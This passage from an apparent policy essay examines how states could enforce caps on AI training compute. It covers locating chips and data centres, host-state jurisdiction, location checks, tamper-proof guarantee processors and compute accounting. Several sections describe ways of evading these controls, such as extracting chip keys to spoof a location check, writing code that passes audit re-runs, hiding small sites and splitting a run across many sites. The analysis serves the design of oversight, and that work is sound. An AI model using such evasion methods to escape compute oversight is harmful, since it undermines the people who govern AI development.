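A developer's home state has the most power over it but is often the least willing to use that power. Its regulator may depend on the company for expertise, and its politicians may see the company as a national champion. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, two of which later crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the EU did so a day later. The United States followed on 13 March 2019, after most of the world had already acted.

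Foreign regulators were useful in that case because they controlled their own airspace and had no reason to protect Boeing. The AI Office could play the same role for American models, and American officials could do so for Chinese ones. But foreign regulators may also want to block a model to help a domestic competitor. Published standards and a right of appeal make this harder. The EU publishes its standards and lets companies challenge fines before the EU Court of Justice. Washington has kept its framework secret, so outsiders can't check whether it includes either safeguard.

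### Retaliation against the regulator

A foreign developer's home government may also punish those who regulate the developer. In December 2025 the United States imposed entry bans on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the EU's rules for online platforms, and on four campaigners against online abuse and disinformation. President Trump had already threatened tariffs over European fines on American technology companies.

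Even a small rise in US tariffs could involve more money than a fine on the developer. EU countries sell roughly €500 billion of goods a year to the United States, so one extra percentage point of tariff on all of them would add about €5 billion a year in duties, although American importers would bear part of it. The Commission could impose a one-time fine of at most €1.2 billion on the San Francisco developer. A commissioner who wanted to withdraw a popular American AI model would have to convince exporters, such as carmakers in Stuttgart, that it was worth the risk of higher tariffs.

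Retaliation is less likely when many countries take the same step together, which is one argument for shared registers and certificates. Washington may also become less inclined to retaliate. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU has renewed its push for a global AI agreement, hoping that a weakened Trump will be easier to persuade.

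A 2023 law lets the EU answer economic coercion with tariffs or limits on foreign companies' services. A qualified majority of member governments must support using it. The governments whose industries sell the most to the United States would have the most to lose from a trade war over a single AI model.

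## What the known location of compute lets a state do

A government acting alone usually has to work through a foreign developer's customers, money or staff, and the developer can move or give up any of these. But the developer can't train a model without chips. A large training run uses tens of thousands of them for days or weeks, in a building that draws as much power as a town, and the state where the building stands can stop the run directly.

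Officials first have to know that a data centre exists. Locatability is how well someone can find chips and data centres and tie them to a place and an owner. It depends on knowing that a chip exists, who owns it and where it is, and a government may know some of these without the rest. Suppose a Taiwanese server maker buys 10,000 chips from Nvidia and sells the finished servers to a firm in Singapore, which promises to install them in Malaysia. Nvidia's sales records show that the chips exist, and the invoice names an owner, but neither shows whether the servers are in Malaysia or were sent on to Shenzhen.

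### Counting the chips and tracing their owners

The existence of advanced AI chips is the easiest fact to establish, because so few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and does much of the packaging that joins each processor to its memory. The memory comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Anyone building a secret chip plant would have to order from these suppliers or replace them. China has partly replaced them. SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips there on older lithography machines, and outsiders know less about how many it produces.

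The chip supply chain is narrow at the chip plants but much wider before them. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) lists metals mined in places as far apart as Kazakhstan and South Africa, and wafers, photomasks and gases from China, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A register of chips would therefore have to start at the plants. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) calls for an international body to keep a register of the plants, the chips and the data centres.

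No such register exists, but researchers have made a fair start from company accounts and analysts' estimates. The research group Epoch AI estimates that AI chips sold by the end of 2025 totalled about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) assigns about a quarter of the total to Google and just over 5 per cent to all Chinese companies together. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) held 71 per cent at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Its *AI Chip Owners* lists a significant minority of the chips under "Other".

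The company that owns the hardware is often not the developer using it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google, so a government has a second company to act against. If Anthropic ignored an order to stop a training run, an order to Amazon might still stop it. But rental deals are often secret, so a government that has found a data center and its owner may not know whose model is training there.

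### Finding the buildings

Modern AI data centres are hard to hide because they produce so much heat and need so much power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes searching satellite images for cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and a substation. After reading that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched images of the county, found freshly cleared land, and recognised the building design from an Amazon site in Indiana.

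The same images give a rough idea of a data centre's size. At a Google site in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit document. But they were badly wrong about a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, where they mistook condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

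*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that by July 2026 Epoch AI had listed just over 60 sites, finished or under construction, with about 27 per cent of the world's AI compute. By September the list had 86 sites and 44 per cent, according to Epoch's *AI data centers*. It now has 99 sites, and on 3 December Epoch estimated its coverage at 46 per cent, with a wide 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Still, a small research group has located roughly half of the world's AI compute from commercial images and public documents, and a government with its own satellites and informants should be able to do better.

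Most of the sites on Epoch AI's list are in the United States, including 15 in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia, but two are in Malaysia. The largest is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI and has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. At 40 per cent of peak speed it could pass a cap of 10^26 FLOP in about two days.

China's share depends on what one counts. Liang reports that China had three of the 60 or so largest AI sites. It has about a tenth of the total performance of the 482 computer clusters in *Compute Power by Geography*, a Visuals for Humans chart of older Epoch data. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts data centres of every kind, including those that do no AI work, and finds a much larger Chinese share.

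| What is counted | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute by owner, end of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | Just over 5% |
| Performance of located AI clusters, to 2025 | 77.6% | 10.8% |
| Power capacity of all data centres, 2026 | 56 GW (about half of the world total) | Over 24 GW (about a fifth) |

American sites are easier to find because companies announce their plans and local governments publish permits, so the middle row probably understates China. But satellite images can also help measure Chinese sites. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used them with public documents to measure a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI computing, nearly a quarter of what Colossus 2 draws, but only about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity, because Huawei's chips are less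 efficient. An inspector who estimated the campus's computing capacity from its fans and generators alone would have overestimated it by a factor of three.

### Why some state can always reach the building

The legal argument from location is short:

1. A state may normally use compulsion only on its own territory, as the judges held in the *Lotus* case.
2. A data centre stands on some state's territory.
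3. So some state may send officials into it, cut its power or seize its machines, wherever the developer has its headquarters.
4. A training run above a high compute threshold needs a large data centre for days or weeks.
5. So for every such run, at least one state has the legal power to stop it while it is happening.

The rule that keeps European officials out of a Californian data centre is also what gives American officials undisputed authority over it.

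The second premise has some exceptions. A data centre on a ship at sea would come under the jurisdiction of the ship's flag state. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 gives jurisdiction over one in orbit to the state that registered it. Some state would therefore have jurisdiction in both cases, even if the ship was registered in Liberia and had never been there. Property that a foreign government uses for official purposes is a harder case, because it is largely immune from seizure. A host state could close a company's data centre much more easily than one on a foreign military base.

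International law lets the host state act, but the state's own law must allow it too. Officials may need a statute and a warrant, many constitutions require compensation for seized property, and a foreign owner may be able to claim damages under an investment treaty. Compelling a company to help can be even harder. Bernabei and colleagues recall that the FBI tried in 2016 to make Apple unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Apple resisted in court, the FBI paid a private firm to break in, and no judge settled whether the government could have forced Apple to help. A state that expects to police training runs should settle such questions before it needs to stop one.

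An inspection can secure records before anyone deletes them. Cutting a data center's power stops a training run, but the developer keeps its last saved version of the model and may continue elsewhere. Disconnecting the site from the grid may not be enough to cut its power, since large sites have backup generators and some have their own gas turbines.

Seizure would cost the owner by far the most. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networks cost about $26 billion per gigawatt, so a 100-megawatt site contains about $2.6 billion of hardware. That is roughly twice the largest fine the European Union could impose on a developer with annual sales of €40 billion. But if the developer rents the site, the loss falls on a landlord who may have known nothing about the training run. That would be unfair, but the threat of seizure would give every data-centre owner a strong reason to ask tenants what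 they are training.

### Ships detained in port

States already enforce international rules in this way against foreign ships. In March 1978 the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. The ship flew the Liberian flag, so Liberia was responsible for its safety, but the oil landed on French beaches. In 1982 the maritime authorities of 14 European countries agreed in Paris to inspect foreign ships in their ports to a common standard. Inspectors detain a ship with a serious defect until the owner has the defect repaired. They apply the main safety treaties even to ships whose flag states never joined them.

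A state could enforce a treaty's limits on foreign-owned data centres in its territory. If Norway joined a treaty capping training runs and the United States did not, Norway could still hold an American company's Norwegian data centre to the cap. Norway would be enforcing its own law within its territory, and the company would have accepted that law by building there.

The comparison with port inspection fails in one important respect, because a data centre has only one host state. A ship calls at many ports, so inspectors in Hamburg may find a cracked hull that Rotterdam missed. If Norway ignores a forbidden run, no other country's inspectors will have a chance to catch it. Norway may also want to keep the customer, whereas port authorities rarely care whether a particular tanker comes back. The host state does have an advantage over a port, since a data centre can't leave to avoid inspection.

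### Host states and supplier states

Location therefore divides the power to compel, which a world sovereign would have held, among a few host states. The states that control the supply of chips and chipmaking machines have a slower kind of power. If the Netherlands or Taiwan cuts off a country, the data centres there keep running, so only a host state can stop a current training run. But a supplier state can stop a developer from keeping up with its competitors. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continues, a developer that matches the record today and gets no more chips will have about 30 per cent of the new record a year later.

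This arrangement can substitute for a sovereign only if dangerous training requires sites large enough to notice. The number of host states and suppliers must also stay small, which becomes less likely as China makes more of its own chips. Most importantly, the host state must be willing to act, because international law permits a state to close a data centre on its territory but seldom requires it to do so without a treaty.

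Willingness is the weakest of these assumptions for the companies that matter most. When an American developer trains in Texas, the host state is also its home state, so location adds little to the power Washington already had over Anthropic in June. Location adds more when a developer trains abroad. The South China Morning Post, as relayed by ServerNews in October, estimated the computing power that Chinese users rent remotely in other countries at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure roughly equals the total that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. The states hosting those chips could cut off a Chinese developer that Beijing chose not to restrict.

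### Checking where a chip is

A chip can leave the country it was sold to, so supplier states want a way to check on it from a distance. One method uses the time a signal takes to travel:

1. A checker sets up a landmark server at a known address.
2. The server sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
4. The server verifies the signature and measures how long the round trip took.

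A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 of them going each way, so the chip is no more than

200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km

from the server. Real cables bend and the chip needs time to compute its answer, so it is probably a good deal closer. A smuggler can add delay, which makes the chip look farther away, but has no way to remove it.

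A chip's reply time limits how far it can be from the landmark server, so the check is more useful when the country of concern is far away. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds from a chip that is supposed to be in nearby Malaysia, the chip cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. Hanoi, however, is only about 150 km from the Chinese border. A server there would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to show that a chip in Hanoi was still in Vietnam, and an ordinary detour in the cable might delay the reply past that limit.

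The test proves only that something holding the chip's secret key was within a certain distance at a certain moment. If a thief extracts the key, a cheap computer beside the server can answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a dedicated radio link would raise the limit in the example from 1,000 to 1,500 km. The owner could move the chip the day after a check. If the chip doesn't reply, it may be in China or in storage, and someone has to check in person. The test also doesn't show who is using the chip or what for.

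Owners who don't want to be monitored see that last limit as an advantage. The campaign group CAIS Action Fund argues that location checks protect privacy and would let American companies export more, because officials could approve a sale without fearing that they would lose track of the chips. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that engineers have already demonstrated them on Nvidia H100s.

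### Smuggling and the Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring some kind of check. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that leave the United States. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) would let the department choose among on-site audits, certificates from American companies that control the chips, signal checks through a landmark server, and other methods.

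Smuggling cases have helped the bill advance. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. In what appears to be the same case, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In May the Senate unanimously passed a separate bill to reward people who report illegal exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Warner's office.

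Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s into China in 2024. That is a tiny share of the world's AI chips and wouldn't close the gap with the American companies. Smuggling on that scale would matter more under a cap on training compute, because someone who gathered 100,000 H100s in one place could pass 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

Reports conflict on whether the chip industry considers tracking practical. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment on his account.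 The company already offers Fleet Intelligence, software announced in December 2025 that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not elaborate on whether the software could prevent smuggling. Customers run it for their own convenience, so smugglers would have no reason to use it.

*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article reposted by Senator Banks's office, reported that Senate negotiators planned in July to add the bill and two other export-control bills to the annual defence act. Congress became keener on such legislation after a national-security scandal around Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whom two House committees interviewed on 1 December, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). The negotiated defence bill, released on 8 December, included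 all three measures. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass them within days. The text still had to go through the House Rules Committee and final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

Passing the act wouldn't produce a working system at once. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version the House committee approved gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. That version also called for "periodic" audits, so an owner who knew the date could move chips before the auditors arrived. Nuclear inspectors can come at short notice to prevent this kind of evasion.

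The act is also an export law, so it would help the United States check on American chips in Malaysia but wouldn't give Malaysia any information about chips in Texas. Other governments would learn the location of American compute only if a treaty required the United States to accept similar checks.

### Chips that report and chips that block

A chip that can sign a message about its location could, in principle, also sign one about what it has done. Aarne and Petrie propose adding a "guarantee processor" to each AI chip, inside a sealed enclosure that disables the device if someone tries to open it. They distinguish two kinds of agreement governments could base on this hardware.

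If a developer exceeded a cap of 10^26 FLOP under a verification-based agreement, its chips would only produce signed, hard-to-forge records of the run. Governments would still have to decide whether the developer had breached the agreement and how to respond. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the guarantee processor stops the chips when the run reaches the cap. Nobody has to catch or threaten the developer, so it doesn't matter how much the developer would have gained from exceeding the cap or whether the finished model could have protected it from sanctions.

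Blocking requires much more precise rules than reporting. Under a reporting agreement, if a company disputed whether several related models came from one run, a court could hear engineers from both sides and decide. Under a blocking agreement, programmers would have to define in advance what counts as a single run, and a mistake would either let a forbidden run through or stop a lawful one with nobody to hear the company's objection.

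Both kinds depend on honest hardware, and Aarne and Petrie would have an international body watch the factories. Among other checks, it would test about one finished device in a thousand very thoroughly. If a government slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production, the chance that at least one would land in the sample is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63 per cent.

If 100,000 devices have been doctored, enough for a large secret training run, sampling is practically certain to find at least one, but the chance of finding a single doctored device is one in a thousand. Aarne and Petrie warn that one compromised device may be enough to steal a powerful model, so sampling is much better at enforcing a training cap than at preventing theft. They therefore propose several other layers of defence, including security cameras and on-site staff from each bloc.

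### Is prevention a sanction?

A chip that stops at the cap works like the speed limiter that European law requires in heavy lorries, which keeps the driver below about 90 km/h, so the police have no violation to fine. The chip doesn't impose a sanction in Hans Kelsen's sense, an act of force that the law attaches to a wrong, because the developer has done nothing wrong yet and nobody has taken anything from it.

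Kelsen recognised that some acts of force respond to a danger rather than a wrong, such as confining a person with a contagious disease. He allowed that "sanction" could be widened to include them. But even that wider meaning fits a blocked training run poorly, because the owner still has the chip and can use it for everything else.

Other features of the same hardware come closer to being sanctions. If the enclosure disables a chip because the owner tried to open it, the owner loses property in response to a breach. It is an odd sanction, though, since no official decides on it and a technician might trigger it by accident. Aarne and Petrie also mention an operating licence, a permission the chip needs to keep running. If governments refused to renew a developer's licence because the developer had broken the treaty, that would be a sanction in Kelsen's full sense and a form of outcasting.

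If chips made oversized runs impossible, a legal cap on them would also fail Kelsen's test that people must be able to break a rule. In practice, someone could tamper with the chips or build others without a guarantee processor, so the treaty would have to forbid and punish both. The law likewise penalises lorry owners who tamper with the speed limiter. Blocking therefore still requires sanctions, but moves them from developers who train too much to the smaller number of people who make and handle the hardware.

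### Who would control the rules

Like any compute threshold, the rules in the chips would need updating from time to time. Anyone who could update them alone could change what developers in a hundred countries were able to train by sending a single signed message, without a vote in those countries' parliaments or police to enforce the change. Because each update would both make the law and enforce it, whoever controlled the updates would be very nearly the central authority that is otherwise missing, within the limits of what chips do.

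Other governments would be reluctant to give the United States such power. Bernabei and colleagues quote France's AI Commission as complaining that even President Biden's 2023 executive order, which mostly required reports, would reinforce "American dominance".

One of Aarne and Petrie's designs puts two guarantee processors in each device, one from each of two rival blocs, and locks the device if their outputs differ. Neither bloc could then loosen the rules by itself, but a bloc that had secretly rigged its own processor to give different outputs could shut down the other's chips. Aarne and Petrie reject a different design, in which one bloc makes the only guarantee processor for the other's chips, because a hidden flaw in the licence mechanism might also let that bloc shut them down.

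Updates could require either a consensus of the approving governments or a supermajority. Suppose there are five governments, and each has a 90 per cent chance of supporting a sensible update, independently of the others. The update passes 59 per cent of the time if all five must agree, and 92 per cent of the time if four are enough. But a supermajority can impose a rule on the fifth government against its will, as a sovereign could. Consensus avoids this by making each update equivalent to a treaty amendment written in code, which any government can veto. Such vetoes have often paralysed the Security Council.

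If governments can veto the chips' rules, much depends on what the chips do when governments can't agree. If the chips keep running without any rules, a government that dislikes the cap can end it by blocking its renewal. If they stop, the same government can threaten to switch off everyone's AI, including hospitals'. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving each update a limited lifetime and having the chips fall back on a baseline ruleset, which would also serve as a bill of rights. Governments would then fight hardest over the baseline, because it would apply whenever talks failed. But they would settle it once, by consent, before the chips left the factory, much as they would a treaty.

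Even a government that held all the keys would control only the chips, because the buildings would still be on other states' territory. A host state that felt cheated could seize the machines. The enclosures might disable them before anyone could reuse them, but the state could then invest in chips without a guarantee processor. China, for example, is already making its own AI chips.

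## Where the location of compute stops helping enforcement

A satellite image of a data centre looks much the same whether its chips are processing customers' queries or training a forbidden model. A government that has found the building still has to learn what the chips are computing, and the developer will rarely want outsiders to know.

### Checking what the chips compute

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split the task in two. Inspectors have to confirm that the work a developer declares is what the developer says it is. They also have to confirm that the developer did no other large-scale work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method called compute accounting that does some of both:

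1. The data centre keeps a register of every job and the chip-hours it used (one chip-hour is one chip working for an hour).
2. Inspectors run some of the jobs again, in a data centre that both sides trust, and compare the results.
3. They subtract the confirmed chip-hours from the total that the site could have supplied.
4. If the remainder is too small for a forbidden run, the site passes.

Ruling out a large training run gets harder as the period gets longer. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s supplies 7.2 million in a month, so inspectors who confirm a tenth of that month's work can rule out a run within the month. Over a year the site supplies 88 million, and a developer could spread the run across the whole year, so inspectors would have to confirm about 92 per cent of the work to rule it out.

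Re-running randomly chosen jobs is good at catching simple lies. If a developer lies about one job in 50, a sample of 100 will include at least one of those jobs 87 per cent of the time. But a determined developer might write code that passes the test while also doing something else, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such code as an unsolved problem.

Another method limits the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while a model that answers questions sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing fast links within groups of, say, 128 chips and only very slow links out of each group. The chips could still serve customers but could not efficiently train one large model. Inspectors would need access to the building to check the cables, but not to anyone's code.

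Baker and colleagues count six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The last three rely on people and could start fairly soon, but it is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The hardware methods could be much more exact, but a determined state could probably evade them until researchers have solved a long list of problems. Scher and Thiergart also think most methods need years of research, but they note that inspectors with physical access can often make up for missing technology.

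Better checks also reveal more secrets. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that the access that reassures a rival can also expose valuable information. Logs that prove a Chinese site stayed under a cap might show American analysts how efficiently Chinese engineers train their models. Better AI tools for reading the logs would make it easier both to catch cheating and to extract those secrets.

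*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) proposes an accounting scheme for companies that agree to slow their research. Each company would log all its computing and sort it into work that makes AI more capable and work that doesn't. It would publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. In the paper's example, capabilities research takes 66 per cent of a company's compute without the slowdown and 20 per cent with it.

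Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version would withstand serious cheating. A company could use chips outside the scheme, for example, or label capabilities research as something else. They estimate that further audit measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even under strong pressure to cheat.

An error of that size would make a cut from 66 to 20 per cent only slightly harder to detect. It is a bigger problem for a cap on the compute used in a single training run. At Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, 6 per cent of the compute would be about 90,000 H100-equivalents, enough to pass 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

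### Sites too small to see

All these checks assume that inspectors know the building exists. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into three problems: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. They conclude that as the amount of compute needed for a violation shrinks, finding the undeclared chips becomes impossible first.

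They reason that the other two have a crude but reliable fallback. If inspectors can't tell what a monitored site is doing, they can cut its power. If governments can't track new chips, they can halt production, because only a handful of plants make the chips and their parts. Hidden sites have no similar fallback, because no one can cut the power to a building they haven't found.

Satellite detection works well for sites down to about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of that size fits in about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling equipment that is unusual on a building that small. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with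 ordinary air conditioning.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open analysis by Joshua Clymer. His image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Other ways of finding data centres also have limits. Aircraft can capture more detail than satellites, but a state can keep them out of its airspace. Electricity records would show a data centre's steady load, but smelters, paper mills and bitcoin mines have steady loads too, and a foreign inspector would need the power company's help to see the records.

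A developer who actively conceals a site can probably keep a larger one undetected than a developer who doesn't. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think sites near the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They suggest a rough upper limit of a million chips, which is about how many they expect to remain untraced to any owner. The range is wide because they had little evidence on how well concealment works.

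How much a hidden site matters depends on where a treaty sets the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which give a number. The lowest cap is the 10^24 FLOP of Scher and colleagues. A proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues sets the limit at 10^25, and separate proposals by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues set it at 10^27. At 40 per cent of peak speed, hidden sites of different sizes would reach these caps after the following times:

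| Cap on a training run | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

Satellites could do much of the policing of the highest cap, since a site too small for them to find would need more than eight years to exceed it, but they would help little with the lowest cap. Scher and colleagues therefore want monitoring to begin at the equivalent of 16 H100s, which is only possible if governments track the chips themselves. If they tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would need to search only for chips sold before the treaty began, though there would still be millions of those.

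### The same ability from fewer chips

Suppose developing a dangerous ability takes 100,000 chips today, and better methods cut that number by two-thirds each year. It would take about 11,000 chips after two years and 3,700 after three. A project that is hard to hide now would by then fit in a building that satellites would probably miss.

A threefold yearly improvement is towards the low end of current estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three sources that put the rate at about three- to fourfold. One of them, *The Price of Progress* (2025), measured the cost of running models, which may fall at a different rate from the cost of training them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold yearly improvement.

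Other estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median of about tenfold, from results between 2 and 400, and describes the method as quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its figure by averaging the trends at different levels of ability, with weights chosen by judgement. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the evidence, calls it "pretty shoddy", and guesses tenfold, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50.

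The difference between these rates is the difference between several years of useful enforcement and a few months:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10,000 chips are enough | Time until 1,000 are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |
| 50-fold | 7 months | 14 months |

Small hidden sites may benefit less than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large training runs more than small ones. In one comparison, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. However, the paper's largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, and its conclusion about large models relies on extrapolating the results to 10^23.

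Better training data may explain much of the rest. A small developer can get some of that data through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a larger developer's model. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute. Someone with a hidden site could therefore save a great deal of compute by distilling a model that is already on the market.

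The most advanced projects are meanwhile getting easier to see. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The first developer to reach a new ability will therefore probably need an enormous site, which gives the host state a chance to stop it. Later developers will need less compute, so controls on large sites are better at delaying an ability than at preventing anyone from ever reaching it. The table gives a rough idea of how long the delay would last.

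Governments could try to lengthen the delay by restricting research into more efficient training, as Scher and colleagues propose. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much that would help. Such a restriction would also be harder to police than a training cap, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper and test it on a few chips.

### Training across many buildings

A host state can stop a large training run on its own only if most of the run takes place on its territory. Scher and Thiergart warn that many sites of about 5,000 chips might carry out a large run together. In one approach, each site trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the sites periodically combine their changes. Developers have little reason to spread a run across many sites while large runs are legal, but a ban would give them one.

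Twenty such sites would have 100,000 chips between them. If the chips were H100s, each site would draw about 5 megawatts, half the minimum that satellites can reliably detect. Even if slow connections wasted a fifth of the computing power, the sites would pass 10^26 FLOP in 36 days, compared with 29 days without that loss.

Splitting a training run across 20 sites would divide the evidence of it. Each site would do only 5 × 10^24 FLOP, far below a cap of 10^26. If the sites were in ten countries, no host state would find a forbidden run in its own records, and a state that closed one site would slow the run by only 5 per cent. The host states would have to combine their records to detect the run, and most of them would have to act to stop it.

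Developers already spread training over several of their own data centres. Google did this for its Gemini Ultra model in 2023, and Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had linked new AI sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta. These networks don't help developers avoid detection, because every site in them is enormous.

Public attempts to train models over ordinary internet connections have been much smaller. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model called INTELLECT-1 on up to 112 H100s across three continents. By the usual rule of thumb, that run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^26. This is weak evidence about what a government could manage in secret, because a state with its own fibre network could do far better than volunteers on the internet. In 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten described training over slow connections as a trend that would make thresholds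 harder to enforce, but they did not estimate how soon.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors should track chips instead of looking for buildings. A hidden network of 20 sites needs as many chips as one large site, so spreading the chips out doesn't help a developer who can't obtain them unnoticed.

### Data centres in orbit

Some companies want to move computing into space, mainly for the sunlight. No full-scale commercial data centre operates there yet (D Young & Co, *Data in space*). The start-up Starcloud trained a language model in orbit in late 2025, and Axiom Space launched its first orbital data-centre nodes in January 2026 (Atlantic Council). On 1 October Google launched a refrigerator-sized test satellite with four AI chips, which have to shut down after 15 minutes to cool (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Google is taking the data center race off-planet*).

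On 25 November the US Federal Communications Commission approved SpaceX's application for up to a million data-centre satellites. SpaceX must launch the first by November 2033, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Neenan, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). The approval is conditional, and the Commission deferred part of its decision, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026). Blue Origin has applied to launch 51,600 satellites, and *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) lists a similar Chinese project by Adaspace.

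Nobody is likely to evade a training cap by training models on satellites in the next few years. It would take 25,000 satellites like Google's to carry 100,000 chips, and they would spend much of their time cooling down. Satellites are also hard to hide, since other countries track launches and objects in orbit.

The law on who controls orbital data centres is fairly clear. Article VIII of the *Outer Space Treaty* gives jurisdiction over a space object to the state that registers it, and the International Bar Association's *In orbit* applies that rule to these data centres. American officials couldn't visit a SpaceX satellite registered in the United States, but they could order the company to switch it off. If the company refused, it could lose its licence and its managers could go to prison.

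If training moved to orbit, other countries would lose more enforcement power than the United States. When an American company trains a model in Norway, Norway can stop it even if the US government does nothing. If the same company trained the model on American satellites, no other country would have that power.

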